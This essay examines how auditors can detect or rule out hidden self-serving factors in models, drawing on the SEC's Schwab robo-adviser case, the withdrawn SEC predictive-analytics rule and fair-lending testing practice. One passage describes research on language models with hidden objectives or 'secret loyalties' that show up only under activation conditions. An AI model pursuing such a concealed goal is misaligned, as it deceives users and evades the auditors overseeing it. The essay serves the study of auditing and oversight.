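# How much auditing is enough to rule out a hidden self-serving factor in a model

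## What a self-serving factor is and what ruling one out would mean

Firms use models to recommend investments, rank products, set loan terms and answer customers' questions. The firm using a model, called the deployer, often earns more from some outputs than from others, and the customer usually cannot tell whether that affected the output. A self-serving factor is an input or a learned feature that moves a model's output toward the deployer's interest and away from the user's. Steering is the change in outputs that such a factor causes. Auditors who look for steering draw on securities regulation, fair-lending law, studies of online marketplaces and, more recently, research on language models with concealed goals.

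A well-documented case is Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser, which is a service that chooses and manages a customer's investments by algorithm. The broker Charles Schwab advertised it as free of advisory fees and hidden fees. In June 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged three Schwab subsidiaries over the service. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients from March 2015 to November 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their portfolios held. Its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. Schwab profited from the cash by moving it to an affiliated bank, lending it out, and keeping the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest it paid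 to clients.

The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), a proposed rule that cites the case, adds that the adviser had allegedly set the cash allocations in advance at levels that guaranteed the affiliate a certain amount of revenue. The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including a $135 million civil penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

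An auditor who inspected only the optimising part of such a system might have found nothing wrong, because a program can build the best available portfolio around a fixed block of cash. A large cash holding does not by itself show a self-serving motive either, since cautious advisers also hold cash. The firm's reason for choosing that amount of cash, together with its own evidence that the choice left clients worse off, made the allocation self-serving.

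Some traces of a deployer's interest are harmless. An adviser's spreadsheet may have one column for a client's projected return on an investment and another for the performance fee the adviser would collect. The SEC would count the fee column as a conflict of interest no matter how much weight it carries, but it treats whether the firm's interest comes ahead of the client's as a separate question. The column does the client no harm if the advice is at least as good with it as without it. It becomes a self-serving factor if the spreadsheet uses it to screen out investments with acceptable returns because the fee is too small, since the client then loses a good option.

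### How a deployer's interest gets into a model

The plainest way in is through the objective, the quantity that the model maximises. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, described it in July 2023 in the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*: if a firm's optimisation function includes the firm's interest as well as the investor's, conflicts can follow. In symbols, such a model gives each option *a* for a customer *x* the score

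U(a, x) + λ · F(a)

where U is the option's value to the customer, F is its value to the deployer, and λ is the weight on the deployer's interest. Suppose a rival's fund is worth 5.00 to the customer and the firm's own fund 4.90, and the firm earns 0.50 on a sale of its own fund. With λ at 0.3 the scores are 5.00 and 5.05, and the customer gets the worse fund. With λ at 0.1 they are 5.00 and 4.95, and the customer gets the better one. The smaller weight still does damage, because it flips every choice in which the rival's lead is less than 0.05. An auditor who tries only clear-cut cases will miss it. The cash level in the Schwab case is a variant of this route, in which the firm's interest took the form of a constraint (hold this share in cash) instead of a weight.

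A deployer's interest can also enter a model as data, even when the objective refers only to the customer. The SEC gives the example of a neural network that generates investment ideas from large amounts of historical or real-time data, including data on the effect on the firm's revenue. The interest can also enter less obviously through a proxy, which is a permitted variable, or a combination of variables, that carries the information of a forbidden one and affects the output. In another SEC example, a program tells investors to "hold steady" in a volatile market, but only after a certain amount of fee-earning assets has left the firm. The volume of withdrawals is a proxy for the firm's revenue. The SEC grants that this proxy may not harm anyone if the main purpose of the message is to keep investors from overreacting to a short-term fall.

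The remaining route is training, where a model can pick up a self-serving feature that nobody wrote down as an objective or supplied as a column of data. The SEC points out that a chatbot that learns to give investment advice by imitating a firm's past conversations with clients may favour profitable products if the firm's staff did. The firm can make this bias worse by selecting more of the conversations that ended well for it, such as those in which the adviser overcame a client's resistance. Some models also keep adjusting to new data after release, and a feedback loop can then magnify a small bias, a process that engineers call drift. Researchers who study language models worry about a stronger version called a hidden objective, which is a goal that a model pursues and does not reveal when asked. When the goal favours a particular person or organisation, they call it a secret loyalty.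 They have planted such goals in models to see whether auditors can find them.

### Steering without intent

A self-serving factor can arise without anyone intending it. In the clearest example from the SEC's proposal, a firm's algorithm compares investment options on cost. It uses current figures for the options the firm sponsors but outdated, higher figures for identical options sponsored by other firms, so the firm's own options look cheaper.

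For example, a firm's fund and a rival's might hold the same shares and each cost 0.20 percent a year, while the database still lists the rival's at 0.40 percent. An algorithm that only minimises the customer's cost will then choose the firm's fund every time. Here λ is zero, and no variable records who sponsors each fund or how much the firm earns. The engineers could truthfully swear that they never thought about the firm's revenue. The SEC would still count the result as a conflict, whether or not the firm intended it. That seems right from the customer's side, since the customer is equally misdirected either way.

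The word "factor" also doesn't quite fit this example. A good adviser should consider a fund's cost, and the fault lies in the difference in age between two entries. Someone who checks the model's inputs one by one for any that serves the firm will find none.

### What auditors can look at

In a behavioral audit, or black-box audit, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In a data audit, the auditor inspects the inputs or the training data for content that would produce steering. In a white-box audit, the auditor has access to the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and to its internal activity as it runs.

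The stale price makes the system always prefer one of two identical funds, which a behavioral auditor may notice when testing the live system. If the auditor uses fresh test data instead, the fault won't appear, because the data won't contain the old price. A data auditor can find the fault by comparing dates. A white-box auditor would see a model that gives weight to cost and would have no reason to object.

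The chatbot's behavior is easy to sample, but the number of possible conversations is enormous. The firm can audit the training data if it kept the transcripts it used. If the underlying model learned from a large part of the internet, the firm may struggle to find out what the data contained, as the SEC acknowledges. A firm that licenses a model from another company may not see the source code at all, and must then rely on the documentation and its own tests. Even with full access, a firm can learn less than it could from a spreadsheet, which anyone who knows the formula can read, because a language model's weights are a very long list of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret.

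### Finding a factor and showing there is none

A single matched pair can establish that a self-serving factor is present, even if the model's other results are clean. The auditor runs the same customer through the model twice, changes only what the deployer stands to earn, and finds that the advice gets worse for the customer. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the auditor has to repeat the pair often enough to tell the change from noise. A/B testing, which the SEC suggests for some complex systems, uses the same logic. It compares the outputs with and without the factors that involve the firm's interest and estimates the difference. A recommendation of the firm's own fund doesn't by itself prove that a self-serving factor is present, because that fund may be the best on offer.

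Clean results are weaker evidence than a positive finding. They cover only the customers, products, wordings and dates that the auditor tried, and only the factors that the auditor thought to vary. The model may steer only retired customers, or only in close choices like those that a λ of 0.1 would flip. Researchers call the circumstances in which a hidden behavior appears its activation condition, and a model will look honest to an auditor who never tests under that condition. A thousand clean conversations are almost no evidence against steering that happens once in a million. But if steering had been frequent and large within the tested range, the tests would probably have caught it, so any steering that remains is probably rare, small or outside that range.

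A self-serving factor is easier to rule out in a model small enough to read in full, because an auditor can list every path by which the firm's revenue might enter. For example, a spreadsheet that ranks funds by cost and past return has two inputs and one formula, so a patient auditor can check every path, including the dates on the prices. For simple tools like this, the SEC expects that a review of how the tool weights its outcomes could be enough.

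### Four claims a deployer might make

A company that announces "our model does not favour us" could mean any of the following, in rising order of strength:

- We did not intend any self-serving factor.
- We looked for one and found none.
- Any steering is below a stated size and frequency.
- No self-serving factor exists.

A claim about intent is about people, and the evidence for it is design documents, instructions to engineers and testimony. The firm with the stale price could make such a claim in good faith, but Schwab could not have, according to the SEC's account.

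A report that no self-serving factor was found is only as reliable as the search behind it. The SEC considered exempting models that use very large datasets, such as a chatbot trained on much of the internet, where the firm has no reason to believe that the data favour it. The SEC's concern was that firms could then rely on a reasonable belief instead of a test result, and would have a motive not to test because a test could disprove the belief. Even a search that finds nothing does not prove the weaker claim about intent, since the searchers may have missed something that a colleague planted. The list ranks the claims by how much a customer can rely on each, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones.

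An outsider can prove a claim wrong if it states a size and a frequency. Such a claim might say that, for customers who ask this version of the model about retirement savings, fewer than one recommendation in a thousand costs the customer more than 0.1 percent a year to the firm's benefit, with 95 percent confidence. This is assurance in the proper sense, which is justified confidence in a specific claim, with the confidence level and scope stated. Its weak point is the baseline, because the auditor has to know what a disinterested model would have recommended to calculate how much a recommendation cost the customer. That is easy when the choice is between two identical funds. But reasonable advisers would disagree about whether a customer should retire early, and an auditor could miss a modest bias that falls within the range of their advice.

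Customers are likely to hear the company's announcement as the claim that no factor exists. An auditor could perhaps defend that claim for the two-input spreadsheet, but testing alone cannot establish it for a large learned model, because there is always an untested case. Much of the disagreement over how much auditing is enough comes from people having different claims on this list in mind.

### Why lending is a useful comparison

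Credit regulators faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. US law forbids lenders to base credit decisions on race, sex and certain other characteristics. Deleting the forbidden variables is not enough, because a permitted variable, such as the college an applicant attended, may carry some of the same information. Lenders have therefore long had to show that their neutral-looking variables do not stand in for forbidden ones, and they have argued with regulators for years over how thoroughly they must check.

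Three terms recur in that argument. Disparate impact is an unjustified difference in outcomes between protected groups caused by a rule that is neutral on its face. A less discriminatory alternative (LDA) is a model that meets the same business need with a smaller difference between groups. Model multiplicity is the existence of many models that are about equally accurate but treat people differently.

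When several models predict equally well, which is called multiplicity, a deployer can serve its own interest through its choice among them. Suppose it trains twenty such models and releases the one that brings in the most revenue. The choice serves the deployer even though none of the models has revenue in its objective or inputs. An auditor who receives only the released model can't compare it with the other nineteen.

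An auditor can check whether a lender uses a forbidden variable by comparing approval rates between groups, because the variable is a fact about the applicant. That test may not work for a deployer's interest, which depends on products, margins and contracts that the deployer may keep private. The model may also tilt its advice to every customer in the same direction, leaving no better-treated group against which to measure the harm.

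## The view that a model should not be used unless every conflict can be identified

On the strictest view of auditing, a deployer should not use a model with customers unless it can find every way its interest enters the model. The burden of proof should fall on the deployer, on this view, because it knows its own products, margins and contracts better than any outsider and may profit if nobody looks at them closely. The SEC came close to writing this view into law when it proposed a rule on predictive data analytics in July 2023, but it later withdrew the rule.

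The rule would have applied to investment advisers and to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers. It would have covered any algorithm, model or similar process that predicts or guides investment behavior or outcomes, from a large language model to a spreadsheet, if the firm used it in dealing with investors. A chatbot that reset passwords would not have been covered unless it also advised on when to buy.

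The SEC's main reason for going beyond existing law was scale. A firm can send the same conflicted advice through its chatbot, phone notifications and robo-adviser, and reach a large share of its customers before its staff notice the problem. The usual remedy for a conflict is to disclose it, but an accurate disclosure about a complex model that adapts to each investor would be long, technical and always changing.

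Another argument for a strict rule is that it removes an incentive to use models that nobody understands. A firm would have a reason to prefer such models if it could excuse itself by pointing out that nobody understands them.

### Why the definition of a conflict was so broad

Under the proposal, a conflict of interest exists whenever a firm uses a technology that "takes into consideration" an interest of the firm or of someone who works for it. An adviser's fee column therefore counts as a conflict even when it harms no client. A model can also take the firm's revenue into account indirectly, for example by encouraging frequent trading at a firm that earns more when customers trade more.

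The SEC defended this broad definition by arguing that one limited to harmful factors would require a firm to know which factors were harmful before it began to look. If a model has three factors and one of them favours the firm, an engineer can probably see what that factor does. In a model with thousands, the same factor may be harmless or decisive, and nobody can tell which without testing. The argument seems right, though the broad definition means firms must examine a great many factors that turn out not to matter.

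The definition was broad, but it may have left out conflicts involving affiliated companies, since it named only the interests of the firm and of individuals associated with it. The SEC asked commenters whether to add affiliates because many of its past cases over undisclosed conflicts, including the Schwab case, had involved them. Elsewhere the SEC assumed that firms would have to look for conflicts like Schwab's, so it may have counted an affiliate's gain as the firm's own.

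### The three steps

The proposal required a firm to do the following:

1. Evaluate every use of the technology, and every reasonably foreseeable use, to identify conflicts. This step included testing.
2. Determine whether any of those conflicts puts the firm's interest ahead of the investor's.
3. Promptly eliminate any conflict that does, or neutralise its effect.

Much of the rule's strictness comes from how it treats an unclear result at the second step. If a firm cannot rule out that its own interest comes first, the SEC says it should generally treat the conflict as harmful, so an inconclusive audit counts against the model.

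A firm can eliminate a conflict by removing its own interest from what the model considers. If a robo-adviser steers customers to the firm's own funds, for example, the firm could remove any data showing which funds those are. The firm could also end the business arrangement behind the conflict, such as payments from fund companies. Replacing the forbidden factor with a proxy for it does not eliminate the conflict.

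Neutralising a conflict means leaving the interest in the model but preventing it from biasing the output. The SEC's main example is a counterweight, such as extra weight on the investor's costs. The scoring formula U + λ · F shows how hard it is to set the right counterweight. With λ at 0.3 and a fee of 0.50, the firm's own fund gets a bonus of 0.15, so a rival fund must be worth over 0.15 more to the customer to beat it. Doubling the weight on U cuts that margin to 0.075. The rival worth 5.00 now beats the firm's fund worth 4.90, but a rival worth 4.95 still loses.

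If the funds can be arbitrarily close in value, no finite counterweight closes the gap completely. A firm can close it by letting its own interest decide only exact ties. One of the SEC's suggestions is roughly equivalent. It would have the firm weight the other factors so that the biased data can never affect the outcome.

Disclosure alone would not have satisfied the third step. The rule made an exception for conflicts that exist only because a firm wants to attract new accounts, since every business wants customers. The exception did not cover nudging people toward especially profitable activities, such as trading options or trading with borrowed money.

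### What a firm would have had to test

The SEC did not prescribe a method, but it expected firms to put more effort into reviewing more complex models. For an advanced system, it suggested that someone who knows both the programming language and the firm's legal duties should read the source code and documentation. That person should also look at the data the model considers and how the model weights it. The firm could build in features that explain why the model reached a particular output. Testing would matter more for a firm that had only a vendor's documentation, because the documentation might be incomplete.

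The SEC thought a firm could use A/B tests to estimate the effect of a known interest. The firm could also use them to learn which factors a complex model is optimising, and whether any of those factors are the firm's interests or proxies for them. If removing a group of data points makes no difference, the firm has some evidence that the group is harmless.

This kind of test has two limits. With a trained model, a fair comparison may require training a second version without the suspect data, and the SEC acknowledged that training can take a lot of computing power and human feedback. An A/B test also covers only the factors somebody thought to vary, so it can check suspected conflicts but is poor at finding others. This second limit matters more for a rule that requires firms to identify every conflict. The SEC also suggested looking through a model's past performance for signs that it favours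 the firm, which doesn't require suspecting a particular factor in advance.

Firms would have had to test a model before first using it and again before any material change, such as extending it to a new class of assets. Bug fixes and security patches would not normally have counted as material changes. Drift would not have counted either, but a firm might have needed to test more often if it knew its model was prone to drift or if the model ran with little human involvement. A firm that began using a model for a new purpose might also have had to test it again.

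The SEC considered requiring a test at least once a year. It decided against a fixed interval because a schedule that suited a simple questionnaire using unchanging data could be far too infrequent for notifications based on constantly changing data. Whatever schedule a firm chose, it would have had to record the date and method of each test, the conflicts it found and any changes it made as a result.

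### Models that are too opaque to check

The SEC conceded that some models may be "difficult or impossible" to evaluate, such as a large language model that learned from the entire internet and considers millions of data points, but held that a firm's lack of visibility would not exempt it from the rule. Firms could keep using opaque models only if they met every requirement, and the SEC expected that firms unable to identify every conflict would probably fail to do so. The SEC did not ban any type of model by name, but the rule could have effectively banned some.

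It did suggest ways to keep using such a model. A firm could add explanation features, restrict who uses the model and for what, or have trained staff review each output before it reaches an investor. The firm could also offset conflicts it could reasonably foresee, even without proof that they were present.

Some of these safeguards are more convincing than others. A reviewer may well catch a recommendation that is plainly bad for the client, but is unlikely to notice a slight bias spread over thousands of recommendations that each look reasonable. Explanations are least useful against a hidden objective because they would probably omit it. The SEC was also unsure whether firms could build explanation features at all, and asked commenters if it was right to think they could.

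Other parts of the proposal were less strict. A firm had to use reasonable care and was responsible for conflicts it found or reasonably should have found. It would satisfy the identification step if its efforts were sufficient under the circumstances. So a firm that searched a readable model carefully might have complied even if it missed a conflict, but an equally careful search of an unreadable model might not have been enough.

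### The exclusion for large datasets

The SEC considered an exemption for large datasets with no known bias toward the firm, which would have covered many language models. One of its examples was a system trained on all books in the English language. There is a sensible case for exempting such a system, because nobody would compile that dataset to promote a particular mutual fund, and searching it for the firm's interest would be expensive and would probably find little. The exemption would also have let firms afford tools that the full rule might have made too expensive.

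The SEC's worry that exempt firms would avoid testing seems justified, because a firm would lose its exemption if a test found a conflict and would get no legal benefit from a clean result.

The SEC asked whether firms should at least have to investigate how the data was collected. It also asked about data generated by another model, which might carry that model's conflicts.

A large dataset can also be unbalanced. A company that advertises heavily may appear in web text more often, and more favourably, than its rivals, even though nobody chose the text for that reason. A firm may also train a general model further on its own sales conversations. That dataset is much smaller and much more likely to favour the firm, so an exemption based on the general model's original training data would miss the main risk.

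### Objections and replies

Parts of the industry opposed new rules before the SEC had proposed any. In 2021 the SEC asked for views on the prompts and game-like features in trading apps, and received more than 2,300 comments. The trading platform Robinhood argued that conflicts were not new in finance and that investors could deal with them if firms disclosed them adequately. Two trade groups, the Investment Adviser Association and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, also generally opposed new rules. Other commenters warned that investors would be harmed if the SEC did not act.

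The 2023 proposal was "extremely controversial", according to the law blog freewritings.law (2025). 401k Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, objected to the proposal's broad and prescriptive compliance burdens and pressed for its withdrawal or significant revision.

The complaint about breadth has some force. A firm would have had to examine and document a conflict in a spreadsheet even if the conflict did no harm. The SEC's answer was that the broad definition only starts the inquiry, that most of the work falls on complex systems, and that a firm has to remove only the conflicts that put its interest first. Its estimates for carrying out the three steps reflect this:

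| Type of firm | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Simple technology | 25 hours, $11,150 | 12.5 hours, $5,575 |
| Complex technology | 350 hours, $156,100 | 175 hours, $78,050 |

These figures exclude the cost of written policies and record-keeping. The SEC acknowledged that firms might pass the expense on to investors and that small firms could find it harder to absorb than large ones.

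The estimates also raise doubt about how strict the rule would have been in practice. Of the 350 hours, the SEC allotted only 100 to evaluating a complex firm's technology and identifying its conflicts. That may be enough for a competent review, but it is far too little for an exhaustive search of a large language model. Either the SEC badly underestimated the work or it did not expect firms to find every conflict.

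A deeper problem is that a model might have no conflict, as the SEC admitted, while its owner has no practical or affordable way to prove it. A strict rule would exclude that model along with models that do have conflicts. Defenders of the rule can reply that customers cannot tell the two apart, and that the firm is better placed to investigate than they are.

But this reply depends on the model's replacement being better. The SEC expected that some firms would go back to human advisers, who have their own conflicts and whose reasoning no auditor can read. One biased adviser reaches fewer people than one biased model, which favours the strict view. On the other hand, an auditor can ask a model the same question ten thousand times, which isn't possible with a sales force. The strict view is most persuasive where a simpler, readable model would work nearly as well, because customers then lose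 little when the firm gives up the opaque one.

Customers could lose a good deal in other cases. The SEC foresaw that some firms would drop automated advice and that others would update their models less often, leaving investors with higher costs or less tailored recommendations, but added that rapid innovation can also bring flawed products to market. Under the proposal, if a firm reasonably believed that withdrawing a tool would endanger investors more than the conflict did, it could consider keeping the tool running under close monitoring while it fixed the problem. It would still have had to meet its ordinary duties to customers.

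### Withdrawal, and the duties that remain

The SEC withdrew the proposal as of June 17, 2025, along with thirteen others. In its notice, the SEC said that it did not intend to issue final rules on any of them and that it would begin any future action in these areas with a new proposal. The notice does not discuss whether firms could have met the testing duty. Seward & Kissel's *SEC withdraws 14 proposed rules impacting investment advisers* points to testimony two weeks earlier in which the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, promised Congress that the agency would consider how rules overlap and how regulatory burdens build up.

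Older duties still apply whatever technology a firm uses. An investment adviser is a fiduciary, so it may not put its own interest above the client's. The SEC explained in 2023 that an adviser must eliminate, or at least fully and fairly disclose, any conflict that might incline it to give biased advice, even unconsciously. Under Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, a broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when making a recommendation. It must also have policies to identify its conflicts and to disclose, reduce or eliminate them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, told them in 2021 that they must still supervise any function they hand to an outside vendor.

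These duties are narrower than the withdrawn rule in two ways. They do not explicitly require firms to test each model for conflicts before using it. Regulation Best Interest also applies only when a broker makes a recommendation, so it does not cover many of the prompts and rankings in apps where customers choose their own trades.

The adviser's duty still includes part of the strict view. A client cannot give informed consent to a conflict that the adviser is unable to describe, and the SEC's position in 2023 was that the adviser must then mitigate the conflict. An adviser with an opaque model may therefore need to do more than add a general warning to its paperwork. It is less clear how well firms meet such general duties without a specific rule. In 2021, SEC staff reported that nearly all the automated-advice firms they had examined received deficiency letters, most often over matters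 that included their compliance programs and testing.

By late 2026 the SEC was addressing AI through its examinations. In July it created a position covering AI and examinations. Nicodemus (2026), in *By creating a new AI and exams position*, read this as a possible sign of tougher enforcement of the rule on advisers' marketing. Misra (2026), in *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face*, described regulators as stressing firms' existing fiduciary and disclosure duties. In October the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

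SEC examiners reportedly ask more about people than about models. *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (InvestmentNews, 2026) describes requests about how firms train and supervise staff who use AI. *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (Almazora, 2026) covers an industry survey in which 85 percent of respondents called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 points from 2025.

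## The view that a documented, reasonable search is enough

US fair-lending practice developed around a more forgiving standard than the SEC proposed. A lender has to test its model for discrimination, look for a less harmful model if the test finds a problem, and keep a record that an examiner can read. It does not have to prove that the model is free of discrimination. Under the same standard, a deployer could use a model it only partly understood, provided it had searched competently for steering and dealt with what it found. It would tell the public that it had looked for a hidden self-serving factor and found none, and somebody outside the firm would check how well it had looked.

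The federal government removed part of this standard's legal basis in July 2026. Most of the practice is older than that, and other laws still support much of it.

### Two kinds of discrimination and three steps of proof

The federal Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in home loans, and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids it in all types of credit. A lender commits disparate treatment when it treats an applicant differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, or when it deliberately uses a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race. A neutral rule has a disparate impact when its effects are unequal and unjustified, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate.

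From 1977 until 2026, Regulation B, the federal rule that implements ECOA, included an "effects test" borrowed from employment law. The old official commentary appears in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), a guide from the National Consumer Law Center. A dispute under the test has three steps:

1. The challenger shows that a practice falls disproportionately on a protected group.
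2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The lender still loses if it could reasonably have met that need as well by means with a less unequal effect. In employment cases, the challenger has to identify those means.

Suppose a lender rejects applicants who have lived at their current address for less than five years, which excludes 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of another. The lender answers that people who move often default more. The challenger then shows that payment history predicts default equally well and leaves a gap of only 5 points between the groups. The lender loses at the third step, even though it meant no harm.

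These steps carry over to steering with one change. A lender may defend a practice by citing its own losses or profits, but a deployer accused of steering can't be allowed to defend it as profitable, because the customer is complaining about that profit. The business need would have to be one the customer shares, such as accurate or quick recommendations, because otherwise every self-serving factor would be excused at the second step.

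### How a lender reviews a model

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators to find out what lenders do. Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending unit, and the reviews had many stages in common. They spoke to nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators, and people who work in compliance may describe it favorably.

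A review usually starts with a risk rating, which depends on what the model does and how directly it affects consumers. A model that approves or prices loans ranks high and gets the deepest testing, while one that forecasts the bank's own cash needs would presumably rank low.

Reviewers then use their judgment to check the model's inputs for protected characteristics and to decide whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. A former regulator described institutions that keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Green variables have a clear and defensible link to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones are barred from models.

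The lender then checks statistically whether any permitted variable correlates strongly with a protected characteristic. This check can miss variables that form a proxy only in combination. It also requires data on race, which lenders generally don't have outside mortgages, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Interviewees described BISG as an industry standard, and one attributed this to a white paper on the method from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B.

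Lenders also run outcome tests on high-risk models. A common one is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a model approves 60 percent of Black applicants and 80 percent of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Another is the standardized mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores relative to the spread of scores. Lenders check whether chance could explain the gap and whether it is large enough to matter in practice.

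If the gap is too large by the firm's own measure, the lender looks for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model, checks the gap, and repeats this with the next input. A model with fifty inputs therefore yields fifty alternatives. A few firms instead train thousands of candidates with different design choices and pick the fairest of those whose performance falls within 1 or 2 percent of a benchmark.

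A deployer looking for steering could copy most of this, and it would have better data than most lenders do. Lenders have to guess an applicant's race from a name and an address, but a deployer knows what it earns on each product, so its reviewers could measure how closely recommendations follow revenue.

### How much the practice varies

One engineer doubted they had ever seen two institutions run their bias tests and searches for less discriminatory alternatives in exactly the same way. A bank lawyer said the bank often skipped statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because staff weren't sure what they would change. An engineer at another firm described a partly exhaustive search of the whole range of possible designs. Testing mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics.

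Firms also differed over what counts as a problem. One institution compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with that group's past rates, and classifies the model as low-risk if it doesn't make the disparity worse. The equivalent test for steering would compare a chatbot's sales of the firm's own funds with those of its human staff, so a chatbot that had learned the staff's bias exactly would pass.

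The widest disagreement was over how much performance a lender should give up for a fairer model. Some firms accepted no loss. One vendor described modellers whose model scored 0.50 on a common measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, and who rejected an alternative that scored 0.49. The vendor asked why a firm that lets a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. That comparison suggests that accuracy isn't always firms' real reason for refusing.

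Business executives usually make the final decision. They can conclude that a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) isn't worth its cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original model. So a firm can search properly, find a better model, record the finding and still use the original.

The ban on disparate treatment creates a further difficulty. Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build models, so that nobody can put race into one. The builders often can't see the test results either. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another firm gave its modellers an automatic bias estimator but limited the number of runs, because someone who ran it often enough could infer the demographic data. A deployer that kept revenue data from its model builders, so that they couldn't put it into a model, might have the same trouble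 fixing one.

A lender that wants to launch a model that shows a disparate impact often prepares a justification memo for regulators. The memo lists the variables, performance figures and test results, and explains why the firm did or didn't adopt any alternative it found. According to one engineer, many institutions mainly want a "credible performance" of a search to show the regulator. This is the strongest evidence against relying on documentation, because a complete record can describe a poor search. For instance, fifty trials that each drop one input could never find an improvement that requires removing two inputs together. An auditor who reads such a file needs to ask what the search could have found.

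### Why examiners matter more than lawsuits

Employment discrimination law relies mostly on complaints. A worker who suspects discrimination goes to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates and may sue or let the worker sue. Financial regulators can also act on complaints, but supervision lets them routinely send examiners into a lender without suspecting wrongdoing. The examiners inspect the lender's practices and tell it to correct weaknesses. If the lender doesn't, regulators can begin formal enforcement.

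Black and colleagues credit this power, more than private lawsuits, with keeping the lenders' programs going. One lawyer said the firm searched for alternatives more to avoid an unpleasant examination than because it worried about litigation. An engineer said firms had little interest in testing for characteristics other than race and sex because they believed regulators were already satisfied. An interviewee who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular bias testing there and thought insurers wouldn't start unless the law required it.

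This evidence comes from people describing motives at their own workplaces, and no experiment compares similar lenders with and without examiners. Their account is still plausible. Another lawyer pointed out that testing without a legal mandate can add to a firm's legal risk, presumably because the results may be used against it. An examiner who expects to see test results gives the firm a reason to test despite that risk.

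Supervision also has weaknesses. It is confidential, so outsiders can't easily learn what examiners accept. It also doesn't cover every firm involved, since companies that sell credit scores to lenders, for example, fall outside the fair-lending regime. Its strength depends on who runs the agency. Before changing any rule, the CFPB announced in a memo that it would no longer assess bias using statistical evidence alone. Black and colleagues think this essentially ended its reviews for disparate impact.

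### Who should have to search

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that the law should make the firm that develops or uses a model responsible for searching for less discriminatory alternatives. Their argument is based on model multiplicity, the fact that many different models can predict equally well. They argue that if a model has a disparate impact, there is almost always another that performs as well and does less harm. A developer is unlikely to find it by accident, because every choice made during development leaves whole families of models unexamined.

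The developer is also best placed to search for a fairer model. Developers already train candidate models, compare them and adjust them, so they could compare fairness too. A rejected applicant often lacks the data to show that a disparity exists, and almost certainly lacks the money, skill and computing power to build a rival model. If applicants had to find the fairer model themselves, success would depend mostly on their resources.

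The article proposes that a firm defending a model with a disparate impact should have to show that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model. It also proposes that new regulations on algorithms should require firms to search for less discriminatory models and adopt them. As of 2024, no court had ruled on whether such a duty exists.

The case for putting this duty on the firm is even stronger for steering. Credit applicants at least know their own race and sex and can compare their results with other people's. A robo-adviser's customers don't know what the firm earns on each fund, so they may have no reason to suspect anything.

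But if a better model almost always exists, a firm that stops searching has almost always stopped too early. Lenders have complained for years that nobody tells them where the limit is. One industry comment recorded in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) said that regulators and examiners measured disparate impact inconsistently and that credit unions faced shifting findings. Several people in the interview study wanted clearer thresholds, and one engineer wished the CFPB would publish a number.

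Some firms limit the search by budget. The engineer whose firm searched the whole range of designs said that the firm spent a fixed sum on a fixed number of alternatives, and that this was enough to show it could not have done better. A budget is a practical way to decide when to stop, but a firm can't tell from its size how much better the next thousand models might have been.

Defenders of the duty can reply that it requires only a reasonable search, and that courts apply standards of reasonableness all the time. Vague expectations also had some benefit, because a few lenders used the freedom to try newer and more effective methods that an official list might have left out. Others took the vagueness as permission to do the minimum. A regulator could probably keep most of the benefit by setting how much performance a firm must be willing to give up, while leaving it free to choose how to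 search.

### The federal change of 2026

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a final rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective July 21. The rule followed an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the rule as part of wider moves by the Trump administration to curb fair-lending supervision and enforcement. The proposal had drawn about 64,500 comments, most opposed.

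The CFPB based its decision on the wording of ECOA. The Fair Housing Act forbids a seller or landlord to refuse a home or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court has read those words as referring to effects. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, which the CFPB reads as referring only to intent. The CFPB also argued that fear of liability could push lenders to consider race when designing policies and discourage them from trying new ones.

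Opponents answer that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in the 1971 employment case that created the effects test, shortly before Congress wrote ECOA. A 1976 Senate report also stated that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. NCLC adds that regulators and courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA for fifty years. The CFPB concluded that the report and the earlier decisions did not outweigh ECOA's text.

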